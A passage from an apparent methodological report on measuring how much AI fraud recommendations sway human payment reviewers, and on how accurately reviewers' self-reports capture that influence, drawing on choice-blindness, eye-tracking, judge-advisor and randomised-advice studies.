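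People can therefore give fluent and sincere reasons for a choice they never made, and an interviewer can't recognise such reasons by how they sound. This doesn't show that people usually invent their reasons. In 2005 the researchers raised the possibility that confabulation might be the norm and that truthful reporting might be the claim that needs defending. Their data can't settle this, because nobody knew which explanations of the *real* choices were accurate.

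James Moore and Patrick Haggard made a similar point in a commentary published with the 2006 article. They argued that people normally have good information about their own actions, and that the card trick works by corrupting it. A participant holding the wrong photograph can either accept that her action failed or find new reasons that make sense of what she is holding, and finding reasons is easier when little depends on the choice. Moore and Haggard also thought some participants might have noticed the swap but not wanted to say so. They distinguished between knowing what one did and knowing why, and expected people to confabulate about their reasons much more often than about their acts.

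In their reply, Johansson and colleagues denied claiming that introspection in general is confabulated. They said their results suggested only that introspections about some decisions "may (sometimes) be confabulatory". They cited participants' surprise as evidence that few had secretly noticed. They also described a supermarket experiment in which shoppers chose between two jams or two teas and then tasted or smelled the one they had not chosen. Shoppers detected no more than a third of the swaps overall. Even when the jams were as different as cinnamon apple and bitter grapefruit, they noticed no more than a fifth at the time.

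Moore and Haggard had asked for a test on moral questions. Later researchers ran one, and *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports that people noticed between a third and a half of the swaps at the time. That is considerably more than with faces, which fits the commentary, but people still went on to defend many reversed moral opinions.

Wu's own experiment is closer to overseeing AI. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of AI responses and chose the better one, as paid raters do when companies train AI models. For four of the pairs, the next page showed the response they had rejected and asked them to justify choosing it. They failed to report 91% of the 200 swaps. One person had rejected a response about why Lucifer is called the morning star, which wrongly said that Lucifer is a planet. When asked to justify choosing it, the person praised its "specific and accurate information".

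These participants may have had little to forget. Their choices matched the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, when tossing a coin would give 50%, so many of the preferences were probably weak. Some also knew more than they said. Nine people who reported no swaps during the task described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards, although the questions may have helped them to work it out. And some justifications fitted the original response, even though the writer had not objected to the swap. (AI models did the first sorting of the justifications, and Wu reports that all the classifications were then manually verified.)

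For the payment company, the practical danger is a mistake in the records. If the evaluator opens the wrong payment, or the log has the wrong decision, the reviewer may explain that decision without hesitation, and her explanation will not reveal the error. The evaluator should check the record before the interview, and should not imitate the experiments by showing staff false decisions. Doing so would destroy their trust in her and could also affect their work. Wu cites studies in which people carried a swapped preference into their later choices.

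### Helping people remember

Asking overseers immediately after a decision reduces forgetting, but they may still not explain how they reached it. In the gap-filling study by Yang and colleagues, ten students reported their thoughts immediately after each choice. Most of them only said that "traditional" was the answer or that "traditional festivals" was a familiar phrase. Students who thought aloud gave more information about how they had reached their answers. A reviewer asked ten seconds after approving a payment may likewise say "it was fine", so the evaluator needs to ask early and ask for the sequence of thoughts that led to the decision.

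Asking about one specific payment is better than asking what a reviewer generally does with the recommendations, because she can answer a general question from her beliefs about herself. The evaluator should choose the payment, preferably at random, because the reviewer would probably remember an unusual one or pick one that shows her at her best.

The best evidence on replaying the screen comes from usability research. *Reliability of Self-Reported Awareness Measures Based on Eye Tracking* describes an experiment by Guan, Lee, Cuddihy and Ramey (2006), who recorded people using software and then had them talk through a video of their own session that showed where they had clicked. When people said they had looked at something, the eye-tracking record usually confirmed it, on both simple and complex tasks. But they failed to mention 47% of the things they had looked at. They had presumably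 forgotten some of these and may not have thought others worth mentioning.

A replay therefore seems to produce few false claims about attention and many omissions. The result is weaker evidence about the accuracy of reported thoughts, which an eye tracker can't check. People can also more easily report correctly that they looked at a button when the video shows them clicking it.

The same article reports an experiment in which researchers asked people whether they had noticed something, without showing them a replay. People saw 20 popular home pages for seven seconds each, then answered questions about two items on each page. In one version, those who said they had definitely noticed an item had looked at it for about half a second on average, while those who said they had not noticed it had still looked for a fifth of a second. A reviewer who says "I didn't see the recommendation" may therefore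 have glanced at it and forgotten.

People forget some kinds of items more than others. The article also cites a study by Johansen and Hansen (2006), in which people tried to retrace where they had just looked on a web page. They remembered about three-quarters of the photographs, text and navigation elements they had seen, but only 34% of the logos. A recommendation that appears in the same corner of every payment screen might be as easy to forget as a logo, though nobody has tested this.

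Some researchers add the person's eye movements to the replay. In *Gaze Path Stimulation in Retrospective Think-Aloud*, people who watched this kind of replay said more than people who thought aloud during the task. But people can say more without remembering more, as the addition problems showed. Russo and colleagues also got longer reports from gaze replays, but these are especially doubtful because the researchers had asked students to "explain why you looked where you looked", an instruction they later admitted was improper. In *Eye tracking in retrospective think-aloud usability testing*, Elbabour, Alhadreti and Mayhew compared replays with and without eye movements among 24 people and judged both effective.

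Recording people's eye movements can also affect them negatively. Of the 17 students whose eyes Yang and colleagues tracked, 13 said it had, though nearly all of them called the effect small or temporary. One tried not to look at any word for too long. A plain screen recording is probably enough unless the evaluator needs to know whether reviewers read the recommendation.

A recording is also safer than reopening the payment. It shows only what the reviewer had on her screen, in the order it appeared, and it stops when she decides. A reopened payment contains pages she never visited and perhaps a note that the money was stolen. To limit reconstruction further, the evaluator can first ask the reviewer for an account from memory, then play the recording and record anything she adds separately. The additions may be real memories, but they deserve less confidence.

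The evaluator should also ask what the reviewer was thinking before asking why she approved the payment. The argument for this order is mostly theoretical. A reviewer who has just given a good reason may fit her memories to it. If she describes her thoughts first, the evaluator can check her reason against that description. In the choice-blindness experiments, people only had to give reasons, so they never had to recall making the choice.

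### Confabulation and self-protection

These techniques help a reviewer who is trying to remember, but they do little if she is trying to stay out of trouble. She is answerable for the decision, so she has a motive to claim that she made it independently. She can do this without lying, by mentioning the ten seconds she spent on the account history and leaving out that she had already made up her mind.

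A reason written in a case file justifies a decision, but it may not describe how the reviewer reached it. An auditor can see from the note "Established customer, amount in line with history" why approving a payment was defensible. The reviewer may have approved it because it was recommended, then looked for a suitable reason to write down. She would not have been deceiving anyone, because the company wanted grounds for the decision, not a description of her thinking. An evaluator would therefore be wrong to count such notes as evidence of independent judgement.

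The same motive can also lead reviewers to overstate how much they relied on the system. If a payment turns out to be fraudulent, a reviewer who barely glanced at the recommendation to approve it may say she relied on it, because that shifts the blame to the system. Before interpreting an account, the evaluator should therefore ask which answer would have been most convenient for the reviewer when she gave it.

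Confabulation and self-protection are hard to separate in a single account. In their reply to Moore and Haggard, Johansson and colleagues quote the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who thought that people's explanations of themselves mix the two inseparably, with occasional good theorising. The evaluator has a better chance of separating them by comparing groups. She can randomly assign reviewers to an outside interviewer who promises confidentiality or to one who reports to their manager. If the second group claims more independence on similar payments, self-protection explains at least part of the claim. If the groups agree, they may all be honest, they may all be confabulating, or the first group may not have believed the promise.

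Telling reviewers that their answers can be checked may be simpler, but it may not help much. In the home-page study, half the participants knew that an eye tracker was recording them. They said they had definitely noticed 48% of the items, compared with 42% for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But nobody had any reason to lie about noticing an advertisement, so the result is a poor guide to what people say when their jobs are at stake. Moore and Haggard observe that people who feel guilty tend to excuse what they did rather than deny it. If so, warnings about checks will most improve answers to questions about what reviewers did, which they were less likely to misreport anyway.

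### Rewriting one question

Suppose a reviewer approved a £2,300 payment to a removal firm in the morning. At the end of her shift, the evaluator asks her, "Why did you approve the removal firm? Did you check it properly or just go with the AI?"

The question requires the reviewer to give a cause before she has recalled anything, and it comes hours and many payments after the event. It offers two answers, one of them shameful, and leaves out the likely possibility that she did some of each. It also reveals what the study is about, which will affect her answers for the rest of the interview and her work the next day.

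A better interview takes place within a few minutes of the decision, before anyone knows whether the payment was fraudulent. The evaluator first explains who will hear the answers and says that "I don't remember" is a perfectly good one. She then asks:

1. "You've just approved £2,300 to a removal firm. Do you remember that one?" If the reviewer doesn't, the evaluator records this and moves to another payment. Pressing her would produce a description of a typical payment.

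2. "Tell me what went through your mind, from when it opened until you pressed approve." The screen stays off. The evaluator doesn't mention the recommendation, so that if the reviewer does, it is her own recollection.

3. "Here is the recording. Tell me anything else you remember thinking, and say if you're working it out rather than remembering it." The recording stops at the moment of approval. People can't always tell memory from inference, but the instruction makes it respectable to admit to inference.

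4. "When did you first lean one way or the other?" The evaluator compares the answer with the recording to see which pages the reviewer had opened by then. If she was already leaning towards approval before she opened the account history, the history may have served only to confirm her view.

5. "What do you remember about the system's recommendation?" A direct question is necessary because people leave out so much, but it may also prompt a false memory. The evaluator asks it even if the reviewer has already mentioned the recommendation, so that every interview is the same.

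6. "What were your reasons for approving it?" By now the answer can't influence the earlier ones. The evaluator files it as a justification and can compare it with the note in the case file.

The reviewer might answer the second question with "Removal firm, normal sort of amount, fine." While watching the recording, she adds that she had seen "approve" by then. When asked about the recommendation, she says that it gave the firm's trading history as its reason and that she was relieved, because the queue was long. She says she approved the payment because of the amount and the firm's trading history. The evaluator now has an unaided memory of two details, a prompted memory of reading the advice, a report of relief that the reviewer had no obvious motive to invent, and a stated reason, the trading history, that matches the system's own. The reviewer may have checked the trading history herself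 or repeated what she read, and the recording will show whether she opened the page.

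## Measuring what the AI advice did and scoring reports against it

A screen recording can't show whether the reviewer would have approved the payment to the removal firm without the AI's recommendation. To check what she says about the AI's influence, the evaluator has to measure that influence separately.

### Deciding before and after the advice

In most of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, people gave an answer before seeing the advice and again afterward. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) calls this design a judge-advisor system. At the payment company, the reviewer would see a payment with the recommendation hidden and choose "approve" or "block". She would then see the recommendation and confirm or change her choice.

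This gives a result for each payment. If a reviewer first chose "block", saw "approve" and then approved, she switched, and a later claim that she had meant to approve all along conflicts with the record. Some reviewers would have changed their minds on a second look anyway. To allow for this, the evaluator can ask for a second answer on some payments without showing advice, and count how often reviewers move to the answer the system would have recommended.

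Published switch rates use different denominators. Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, in *Under what influence* (2026), review a dozen measures of reliance. One, the switch fraction, divides switches by the number of initial disagreements, but a similar measure in their own framework divides them by the number of recommendations given. If a reviewer handles 200 payments, disagrees with the system at first on 40 and switches on 16 of those, her rate is 40% by the first definition and 8% by the second.

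A reviewer can switch to the AI's answer only when the two initially disagree. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) combined ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. People and the AI initially disagreed in about a third of cases. In those cases, people adopted the AI's answer only 34% of the time when it was right, and kept their own correct answer 80% of the time when it was wrong. At that rate of disagreement, an evaluator who wants 200 chances to switch needs about 600 payments.

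If reviewers give a number instead of a verdict, the evaluator can calculate the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves towards the advice as a share of the distance between it and her first answer:

weight of advice = (final − first) ÷ (advice − first)

Suppose a reviewer scores a payment's suspiciousness at 40 out of 100, sees that the system scored it 80, and changes her score to 60. The weight she gave the advice is (60 − 40) ÷ (80 − 40), or 0.5. A weight of 0 means she kept her original score, and 1 means she adopted the system's score. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that, of the common measures of reliance, only this one extends to numerical estimates.

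The formula is unreliable when the first answer and the advice are close. A reviewer who starts at 40, sees 42 and ends at 50 gets a weight of 5, which makes no sense as a share. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), an experiment on forecasting, therefore left out gaps of less than five units and limited the remaining weights to between 0 and 1. With that limit, a person who moved away from the advice gets a weight of 0, the same as someone who ignored it. The version in Campagner and colleagues' table is worse because it uses absolute distances. A reviewer who starts at 40, sees 80 and drops to 20 gets 0.5, the same as if she had moved towards the advice and ended at 60.

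If her first score equals the advice, the formula divides by zero, so the evaluator learns nothing from it. The advice may still have made her more confident or led her to stop checking. Recording her confidence before and after the advice would reveal the first effect but not the second.

### What committing to a first answer changes

Reviewers don't give a first answer on the company's normal screen, and asking them for one may change how they use the advice. Experiments have produced conflicting results on the direction of the change.

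In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) had about 300 people online predict whether university students would graduate or drop out. Some saw the AI's prediction immediately, and others had to answer first. The AI was wrong about four of the 15 students. The odds of ending up in agreement with a wrong prediction were about 1.6 times as high for participants who answered first. The researchers think that people who had already worked on a case may have been more open to the AI's prediction. But they also cite one earlier study in which veterinary radiologists who answered first agreed with the AI less often, and another in which answering first reduced people's acceptance of wrong advice.

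Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, had 86 people judge whether two photographs showed the same man. The AI was right about 92.5% of the pairs. In one condition, people saw its prediction with the photographs. In another, they answered first and saw the prediction only if it contradicted them. When it did, they switched their answer 44% of the time.

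Their results for wrong predictions show how misleading a comparison between the two designs can be. Based on the article's breakdown of all decisions, when people saw a wrong prediction from the start, about 28% of their answers matched it. When they answered first, about 38% of final answers matched it. About 26% of first answers had already matched the wrong prediction before anyone saw it, and people whose first answers differed switched to it about 16% of the time. Comparing only that 16% with the 28% would make answering first look like a clear improvement.

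An evaluator who had only the 28% figure might call it over-reliance, but people made nearly as many of the same mistakes (26%) without seeing the AI's prediction. Each person saw only three wrong predictions per condition, so all these percentages are rough. Kokje and colleagues also conclude that showing advice later makes people reject more correct advice. That conclusion has a similar weakness in this experiment, because people who saw correct advice only after contradicting it were already inclined to disagree. As a share of all decisions, people rejected correct predictions slightly less often when the advice came later (4.0%) than when it was visible from the start (5.6%).

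When the advice appears may also matter. In *First Impressions* (2026), AI summaries affected people's ratings more when shown before users' reviews than after them. The reviews had the same effect in either order. The company's normal screen shows the recommendation from the start, so a test that shows it only after the reviewer has studied the payment may understate its usual influence.

Reminding people of their first answer also complicates the measurement. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists reread mammograms with an AI's help four weeks after their first reading, and could see their original ratings. The researchers describe this as reassessment in an "anchored" setting, not as an independent reading with AI.

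To test whether answering first changes how reviewers use the AI's advice, the payment company can have some reviewers answer before seeing it while others use the normal screen. The evaluator then compares how often each group's final decisions match wrong advice. If the rates differ, she can still use the first answers to check what reviewers say about changing their answers, but not to estimate how much they rely on the system in their usual work.

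### Varying the advice at random

An evaluator can measure the advice's influence without asking reviewers for a first answer by randomly assigning "block" or "approve" as the advice on each test payment. Suppose reviewers block 70% of the payments when the advice is "block" and 40% when it is "approve". Random assignment makes the two sets of payments alike on average, so the difference of 30 percentage points comes from the advice.

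This means that at least 30% of the decisions depended on the advice. To see why the true share could be higher, consider the four ways in which a reviewer might respond to a payment:

| Response to the payment | If the screen says "block" | If the screen says "approve" |
|---|---|---|
| Always blocks | Block | Block |
| Always approves | Approve | Approve |
| Follows the advice | Block | Approve |
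| Does the opposite | Approve | Block |

The 70% consists of payments that reviewers would block whatever the advice and those on which they follow it, while the 40% consists of the same always-blocked payments and those on which reviewers do the opposite of the advice. The difference means that following the advice is 30 percentage points more common than doing the opposite. If reviewers never do the opposite, 30% of decisions depend on the advice. If they do the opposite on 10% of payments, they follow the advice on 40%, so half of all decisions depend on it. The two block rates alone would allow the share of decisions that depend on the advice to be as high as 90%.

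*Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) assumes that a recommendation can only move people towards the recommended action, an assumption called monotonicity. This is reasonable for most payments, though a recommendation might sometimes push a reviewer anxious to look independent the other way. The lower bound of 30% doesn't depend on this assumption.

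The evaluator can now check the reviewers' counterfactual answers. After each decision, she asks, "Would you have decided differently if the system had recommended the opposite?" Suppose they say yes for 12% of decisions. If all of those answers are right, another 18% of decisions (30% − 12%) depended on the advice without the reviewer reporting it. If some are wrong, the unreported share is larger.

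Each reviewer saw each payment with only one recommendation, so nobody can tell which decisions make up the 18%. For the same reason, even if reviewers had said yes 30% of the time, the evaluator couldn't conclude that their reports were accurate, because they might have said yes for the wrong payments.

Dividing the payments into types can help locate unreported influence. Suppose that half are borderline, and that reviewers block 75% of these when advised to block and 15% when advised to approve. They block 65% of the clear-cut payments whatever the advice, so the overall rates are still 70% and 40%. If reviewers report an influence on 12% of each type, at least 48% of the borderline decisions have an unreported influence. That is at least 24% of all decisions, compared with a minimum of 18% when the types are combined. The reports of influence on clear-cut payments are probably false,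 unless some reviewers followed the advice and an equal number did the opposite.

These bounds also have a margin of error. With 200 payments under each recommendation, the 95% confidence interval for the 30-point difference runs from about 21 to 39 points. The interval is wider if a few reviewers make many decisions each, for the same reason as in the think-aloud comparison.

Advice chosen by coin toss is wrong half the time, and reviewers who notice will stop following it. The company can instead reverse the recommendation on a small share of past payments. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), participants in the control group received AI advice on eight financial decisions, and on two chosen at random the AI recommended the alternative option. At the payment company, the system's one-line reason would have to change along with the recommendation,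 so the evaluator would be testing both together.

Hiding the advice at random is safer on live cases because nobody receives false advice. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) did this at bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin. A formula calculated a recommendation for every arrested person, either cash bail or release without a deposit, but the judge saw it only in a randomly chosen subset of cases. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 75.5% of cases when it was visible and 69.9% when it was hidden. Seeing the recommendation raised agreement by only about 5.6 percentage points, but an evaluator with only the first figure could easily have credited the formula with most of the judge's decisions.

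The effect was larger for harsh recommendations. When the formula recommended cash bail, seeing the recommendation raised the judge's use of bail from 43% to 52%. When it recommended release, seeing the recommendation lowered the use of bail from 15% to 11%. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the recommendations did not significantly improve the accuracy of the judge's decisions.

Hiding the advice shows how many decisions depended on having a recommendation at all, while reversing it shows how many depended on what the recommendation was. An evaluator who hid the advice therefore needs to ask reviewers "Would you have decided the same without the recommendation?", and one who reversed it needs to ask "What if it had said the opposite?"

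### Fitting weights to many decisions

With enough decisions, the evaluator can estimate how much weight a reviewer gave the recommendation, using the method that Morris and colleagues applied to choices of homes and films. The recommendation becomes one more item in the sum:

tendency to block = (w₁ × amount) + (w₂ × new account) + (w₃ × recommendation)

The evaluator can use the fitted weights to check a claim about a pattern, such as "I mostly go by the amount", which no single payment could confirm.

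On ordinary payments, the system and the reviewer respond to many of the same facts. If the system recommends blocking whenever an account is new, a reviewer who copies it and one who distrusts new accounts herself will block the same payments, and no calculation can separate w₂ from w₃. Randomising the recommendation on test payments solves this by making it independent of the account's age.

A reviewer's report and her fitted weight can still disagree when both are right. If the recommendation only changed how she read the history, she can truthfully say that she gave the recommendation no weight. But the model includes the history only as it appears on the screen, so the effect of her changed reading is counted in the recommendation's weight, w₃, which comes out large. The fitted weight is the better measure of influence, but a large value doesn't show that she misdescribed her method.

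The way of combining decisions also affects the answer. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* gives two measures of how far people relied on three sources of advice when making the same forecasts:

| Source of the advice | Fitted weight | Average weight of advice |
|---|---|---|
| A company's AI | 0.65 | 0.38 |
| A personal AI | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| A human expert | 0.55 | 0.44 |

People relied on the company's AI most by one measure and least by the other. Neither ranking is firm, since the 95% confidence interval for the human expert's fitted weight runs from 0.37 to 0.71. But the columns differ partly because the fitted weight counts large disagreements more heavily, while the average counts each participant equally and leaves out the smallest disagreements.

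Suppose a reviewer initially scores two payments at 40 each. The system scores the first at 50 and she stays at 40, so her weight of advice is 0. It scores the second at 80 and she moves to 70, so her weight is 0.75. The average is about 0.38. But a single weight fitted to both payments by least squares, the standard method of fitting a line, is 0.71, because least squares gives more influence to the payment where her initial score and the system's were further apart. If she reports that she gave the advice "about a third" of the weight, her report is close to the average but far below the fitted weight. The evaluator therefore needs to choose the measure before seeing the reports.

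### Following clicks and eye movements

Click logs and eye trackers can show whether a reviewer looked at the history before she approved a payment, but not whether she used what she saw.

The same kind of click can have opposite meanings. In one of Kokje and colleagues' experiments, people could press a key to see the AI's prediction. They pressed it on 27% of trials, and then agreed with the prediction more than when it appeared automatically. In another experiment, the prediction was always visible and the key revealed the AI's rating of how similar the two faces were. People pressed it on 13% of trials, and on those trials they agreed with the AI less than usual. The researchers suggest that people asked for the prediction when they were undecided and for the rating when they doubted the prediction. If a payment reviewer clicks "show details" next to the recommendation, you can't tell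 from the log whether she was undecided or doubted the recommendation.

Han, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, tracked the eyes of 56 people with clinical training as they looked for fluid around the lungs in 24 chest X-rays. An AI gave wrong advice on six of the X-rays. Some participants saw an evidence card that identified which part of the X-ray to check. When the advice was wrong, these participants moved their gaze between the AI's output and the X-ray 8.5 times on average, compared with 6.0 for the others. They also looked at the X-ray for 5.1 seconds, compared with 4.3.

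This looking did not ensure a correct decision. Participants rejected wrong advice 56.5% of the time with the card and 51.2% without it, but Han and colleagues do not treat the difference as evidence of better diagnosis. They warn that gaze is not a direct measure of comprehension or verification, and that looking back and forth may also reflect uncertainty or a demanding interface. A reviewer who says "I compared the recommendation with the history" may have an eye-tracking record with many such movements and still have accepted a weak reason.

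The same study shows how changing the screen can distort a log. The researchers recorded whether each participant took at least one checking action, such as zooming in. Opening the evidence card counted, but only one group had a card, so that group had an extra way to be counted as checking. Han and colleagues therefore treat this measure as secondary. If the payment company adds a "view evidence" button, its recorded rate of checking may rise even if reviewers examine payments no more carefully.

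### Scoring the reports

Before scoring a report, the evaluator has to find a record of the same thing.

| What the reviewer reports | What to compare it with | What remains unverified |
|---|---|---|
| "I opened the history before deciding" | Click log | Whether the history mattered |
| "I looked at the recommendation first" | Eye tracking | Whether she took it in |
| "I changed my mind after seeing the recommendation" | First and final answers | Whether a second look alone would have changed it |
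| "The opposite advice would have changed my decision" | Randomised advice over many payments | Whether she is right about this payment |
| "I gave the recommendation little weight" | Fitted weights, with the advice randomised | Whether it changed how she read other evidence |

Suppose the evaluator collects 200 decisions in which a reviewer's first answer differed from the AI's recommendation. After each one, she asks the reviewer whether the recommendation influenced the decision.

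| | Reported influence | Denied influence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to the recommendation | 50 | 30 | 80 |
| Kept her first answer | 12 | 108 | 120 |

The hit rate is the share of switches that reviewers reported as influenced, 50 ÷ 80, or 62.5%. The false-alarm rate is the share of non-switches that they reported as influenced, 12 ÷ 120, or 10%. The reports match the behaviour in 158 of the 200 cases, or 79%. Taken alone, that figure makes the reports look more informative than they are, since denying influence every time would have matched the behaviour in 60% of cases. The difference between the hit rate and the false-alarm rate is more useful, because if the two were equal, a reviewer's answer would not help predict whether she had switched.

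How much a single report can be trusted also depends on how often reviewers switch. Here, 50 of the 62 reports of influence (81%) followed a switch. If reviewers had switched on only 20 of the 200 payments, with the same error rates, they would have produced about 12.5 correct reports of influence and 18 false ones. Only 41% of the reports would then have followed a switch.

The two rates also let the evaluator correct a later set of reports for which she has no first answers. Suppose reviewers then report influence on 40% of decisions. Some of these reports are hits and others are false alarms, so if p is the true share of switches:

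0.40 = (0.625 × p) + (0.10 × (1 − p))

p = (0.40 − 0.10) ÷ (0.625 − 0.10) ≈ 0.57

With the correction, we estimate that reviewers would have switched in about 57% of these decisions, not 40%. Epidemiologists use the same correction when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. The correction applies only to the group and doesn't identify which denials were wrong.

It is also less precise than it looks. The evaluator estimated the hit rate from 80 switches and the false-alarm rate from 120 other decisions. Even if all 200 decisions were independent, the uncertainty in these two rates alone would give a range of about 45% to 69%.

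A bigger danger is that the rates may differ in the later decisions. If only the hit rate had changed, falling to 50%, the true share would be 75%. If only the false-alarm rate had changed, rising to 20%, the true share would be 47%. There are good reasons to expect such changes at the payment company.

The test may make reviewers' reports more accurate. A reviewer who has just clicked "block" and then "approve" has an obvious sign that she changed her mind. On the normal screen, she sees the recommendation from the start and may never form an initial view that she could remember abandoning. Her hit rate there could be much lower, so a correction based on the test would understate the AI's influence.

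The difficulty of the payments may also affect reviewers' hit rate. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) includes an exploratory analysis of 206 decisions, made by 27 people, in which the person's first answer differed from the AI's. People switched to the AI's answer 81.8% of the time when they were least confident in their own, and 35.9% of the time when they were most confident. A batch of difficult payments will therefore contain more switches by people who were guessing. Reviewers plausibly remember giving up a firm view better than giving up a guess, which would lower their hit rate on difficult payments. The analysis measured switching but not reports of it, so it can't show whether this happens.

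Motives can also differ, since a reviewer may admit to an influence in a confidential test but deny it in an audit that her manager will read. A new version of the system, a new reason on the screen or a reworded question could also change either rate.

The evaluator can reduce these problems by scoring reports on a small random sample of payments within the normal work, using the same question and the same promise about who will read the answers. Before relying on the correction, she can test it on a second batch for which she has first answers. If the correction predicts that reviewers switched on 57% of payments but they actually switched on 35%, she knows the error rates have changed.

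### When behaviour is an imperfect yardstick

The scoring counts a switch as influence and a kept first answer as no influence, but either can be wrong. Some of the 80 switches may have come from a second look at the payment, so a reviewer who denied that the AI influenced her could be right. Some of the 12 reports scored as false alarms may be accurate, because advice can affect a reviewer without changing her verdict. Campagner and colleagues define influence broadly enough to include a change in a person's perception of a decision or in her confidence.

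An experiment with doctors shows how much a record of agreement with AI advice can miss. For *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) recruited 228 US critical care physicians to choose fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each physician considered four to six complex cases, with 14 to 16 possible treatments per case. Five experts had rated every treatment beforehand without seeing the AI's advice.

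The physicians received one of three kinds of advice: a single recommended treatment, several options to consider, or options to avoid. Each physician also handled one randomly chosen case without advice. The researchers chose complex cases, on which the AI tended to perform poorly.

Physicians who saw a single recommendation chose an optimal treatment in 56.3% of decisions, far more than the 31.8% they would have achieved by always following it. Physicians without advice chose an optimal treatment in 47.1% of decisions. The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't establish that the recommendation helped.

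Physicians chose exactly the treatment the AI recommended in 26.8% of decisions, compared with 8.0% when they had no advice. A measure of agreement would count the other 73% as not following the AI. The researchers also looked at adjacent treatments, which differed from the recommendation by one step in either the fluids or the drugs. Overall, physicians chose these about equally often with the recommendation (33.2%) and without it (33.3%), but the share fell from 48.7% to 21.3% when the advice was good. When the advice was poor, the share rose from 25.5% to 38.8%, and adjacent treatments were optimal much more often than those further away.

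Sivaraman and colleagues call this "advice adaptation". They think physicians probably reconsidered the case when the recommendation surprised them, then moved towards it without fully accepting it. The rise under poor advice was not significant by itself, but the contrast with good advice was. The researchers added this analysis after collecting the data. Other researchers would need to replicate the finding before anyone could rely on the size of the effect.

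The physicians' own reports point to the same explanation. After each case, they could select from eight ways the AI might have influenced them. Those who saw a single recommendation were more likely than the others to say that it had given them an initial plan or made them second-guess their own. They also said more often that it had made them reassess the patient, but that difference could be due to chance. One physician wrote that the AI "made me spend more time thinking about the patient", because it felt as if somebody were judging the decision.

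These reports contain information missing from a record of accepted and rejected advice, but they are weak evidence about any one physician. The published analysis compares groups and does not show that the people who reported second-guessing themselves were the ones who adapted the advice. The list of eight influences may also have suggested answers some physicians would not have thought of.

The same thing could happen at the payment company. Suppose the system recommends blocking a payment that a reviewer was about to approve. She phones the customer, learns that the payment is genuine and approves it. If she reports that the recommendation influenced her, the scoring table counts her report as a false alarm, because her first and final answers are the same. But she may have phoned only because of the recommendation, in which case her report would be right.

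The evaluator can separate these two kinds of influence by asking "Did the recommendation change your decision?" and "Did it make you check anything again?" She scores answers to the first question against whether reviewers actually switched their decisions. For the second, she hides the recommendation on a random share of payments and compares what reviewers do with and without it. Suppose that, among payments the system recommends blocking, reviewers phone the customer on 25% when they can see the recommendation and 10% when they can't. Seeing it then prompted a call on at least 15% of those payments. If reviewers report being prompted to phone on only 5%, they are missing most of that influence, even if they never switched a decision.

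## What comparisons of reports with behaviour have found

Several experiments have compared what people said about an AI's advice with how it affected their decisions. The experiments asked different questions, and people answered some much more accurately than others. Most compare group averages, so they can show that a group understated the AI's influence but not which members did.

### Asking what people would have decided without the advice

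Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *The moral authority of ChatGPT*, tested counterfactual answers three weeks after ChatGPT's release. They first asked ChatGPT, in several wordings, whether it is acceptable to kill one person to save five others. Its answers sometimes supported the sacrifice and sometimes opposed it, which gave the researchers opposite advice on the same question.

The researchers then ran an online experiment about a runaway trolley that will kill five people. In one version, participants judged whether it is right to switch the trolley to a track where it will kill one person. In the other, they judged whether it is right to push a large stranger off a bridge to stop it. Before judging, each person read one of ChatGPT's answers, assigned at random. The researchers told some people that the answer came from a chatbot and others that it came from a "moral advisor".

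The advice changed people's judgements in both versions, and it had almost the same effect when they knew its source. In the bridge version it reversed the majority view. Yet 80% of participants said they would have made the same judgement without the advice.

The 80% doesn't prove that anybody was wrong. Suppose that 100 people read advice for the sacrifice and 100 read advice against it, and that 50 in each group would have approved of the sacrifice anyway. The advice changes ten people's judgements in each group, so 60 approve in the first and 40 in the second. Then 90% of people could truthfully say that the advice made no difference. If the other 10% admitted that they would have judged differently, the judgements people said they would have made without the advice would include 50 approvals in each group.

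Krügel and colleagues compared the imagined judgements in this way and found a difference. Compared with people who had read advice against the sacrifice, those who had read advice for it were more likely to think they would have approved of it unaided. This held in both versions and whatever the source of the advice. The simplest explanation is that many people swayed by the advice thought they would have reached the same judgement without it. The comparison didn't need a group without advice, because random assignment should have made the imagined judgements alike on average unless the advice affected them.

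One serious weakness of the experiment is that Krügel and colleagues analysed only 767 of the 1,851 people they recruited, those who could afterwards identify both their advisor and its advice. If people tend to remember advice as agreeing with them, those who had rejected it would have failed this check more often. Excluding them would make the advice look more influential than it was, and would also widen the gap between the imagined judgements.

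When Krügel and colleagues asked the same question about the other participants, people estimated that only 67% of the others would have made the same judgment without advice. Most (79%) also considered themselves more ethical than the others. A payment reviewer may likewise be more willing to say that the recommendations sway her colleagues than that they sway her, but her estimate for her colleagues could be just as inaccurate.

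AI writing assistants can also change opinions. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 people were asked to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some used an assistant that the researchers had set up to argue for one side. The assistant affected the opinions in their posts, as assessed by 500 independent judges, and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

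Williams-Ceci and colleagues followed this up with experiments on biased writing assistants, published in *Science Advances* in 2026. Most participants were unaware that the suggestions were biased and that the bias had influenced them. Rahman, Cowan and Desai note in *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) that warning people about the bias did not remove the effect. However, an average shift in opinion can come from a minority of writers, so some participants who noticed no influence may have been right.

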